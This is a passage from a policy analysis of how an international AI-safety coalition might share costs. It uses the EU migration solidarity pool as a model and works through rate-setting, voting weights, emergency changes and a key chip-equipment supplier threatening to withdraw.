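Reviews put small states at a disadvantage. If every state spends 5 units preparing for a review, that amounts to 5 percent of D's dues but only 1.25 percent of A's. D may also hesitate to criticise A if it depends on A for chips or protection. A short common form would reduce the cost of preparation. Staff from the coalition's secretariat could ask the difficult questions, although A might still resent the findings.

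### Who sets the rates and how often

Every design except pure pledges needs someone to set rates or minimums. Refugee protection has no international body with that power. The legal scholar James Hathaway has called for the UN refugee agency to administer binding quotas, but openDemocracy's *Political realities challenge refugee reform* questions whether anyone has the authority to bind states to them. An AI coalition might give the job to its Executive Council, but the Council's first members, the United States and China, would then set the rates for the intelligence they themselves contribute.

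Suppose votes in the four-state coalition follow dues. A and B together have 70 percent of the votes and can set any rate. If they raise the rate for satellite analysis by a quarter, A can reach its cap of 280 with work that used to count as 224. The coalition loses as much as if A had exaggerated its work, but A has broken no rule. Requiring a majority of states as well as a majority of dues would force A and B to persuade C or D. A technical staff could propose the rates and publish its reasons, which would make a self-serving change easier to spot.

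Fixing a price doesn't end the bargaining. The EU has kept its price at €20,000 per relocation, so governments have fought over the total and the exemptions instead. EU law sets a minimum of 30,000 relocations or €600 million a year. Spain pointed this out in a statement to the Council of the EU objecting to the smaller pool for 2026. While governments were negotiating that pool, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Council Implementing Decision* (2025) used a total of 16,685. That figure is 203/365 of 30,000, and the new rules would apply for 203 days of 2026. The governments agreed on 21,000, which has no such simple derivation.

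Exemptions can matter more than the total. Latvia asked for a full deduction from its 2026 contribution and said it would abstain from the vote, according to a Council of the EU (2025) document. For 2027, ministers used the full 30,000 as the reference, but all six countries that asked for deductions got them, The Brussels Times' *EU to finalise migration solidarity pool as six nations seek exemptions* (2026) reports. Euronews' *EU reduces migration solidarity to 11,000 relocations* (2026) puts the result at little more than a third of the reference number. If the price is fixed, a coalition also needs rules for the total and for who may contribute less.

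Changing rates every year invites repeated fights over them, while rates fixed for many years go out of date as chips and smuggling methods change. Reviewing them every three years, as the UN does for peacekeepers' equipment, looks like a reasonable compromise, provided there is a way to act sooner in an emergency. The draft AI treaty has one for its technical limits. If delay would endanger security, the Coalition Technical Body can immediately change the limits on training runs and chip clusters, and MIRI explains that the change stays in force for 30 days unless the Council objects. Extending this power to rates would be an inference from the draft, and any emergency rate should lapse unless members confirm it, because suppliers would otherwise have a reason to claim emergencies.

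### When a key supplier threatens to leave

Suppose B threatens to leave unless it can use its whole claim of 270 instead of the 210 the cap allows. If it leaves, the coalition loses 90 units of cash and must collect the full 300 from the other three. A's cash payment rises from 120 to 171, C's from 60 to 86 and D's from 30 to 43. The coalition also loses control over the machine, which probably matters far more, so B is in a strong bargaining position.

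Raising everyone's cap to 90 percent would satisfy B but reduce the coalition's cash from 300 to 130. Paying B an extra 60 units from a separate fund would cost A about 34 units, C 17 and D 9. It would also make B's gain from its threat public. The separate payment is cheaper, but other suppliers may copy B unless the coalition fixes the amount for several years and pays it only to states that nobody can replace.

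Planning ahead can weaken some threats. McInnis and Fata report that NATO members decided no single ally should supply more than half of any capability. An AI coalition could follow that rule for satellite analysis or chip laboratories, but not for ASML's most advanced lithography machines. Building a second supplier would take years and spread the technology the coalition wants to contain.

The draft treaty requires a departing state to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters, and other states may still act against it if it then races towards superintelligence. These terms would deter a state that wanted to train prohibited models, but they would be less effective against B, which may only want to sell more machines. B's customers could put more effective pressure on it, because most of the world's advanced chip factories would be in coalition countries and their operators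 could threaten to stop buying.

A coalition can also keep a dispute about money from interrupting enforcement. It could require B to keep its export controls in place while the members argue about credit, and to give a year's notice before lifting them. B could still break that promise, but it would have to violate the treaty openly to win a dispute over 60 units.
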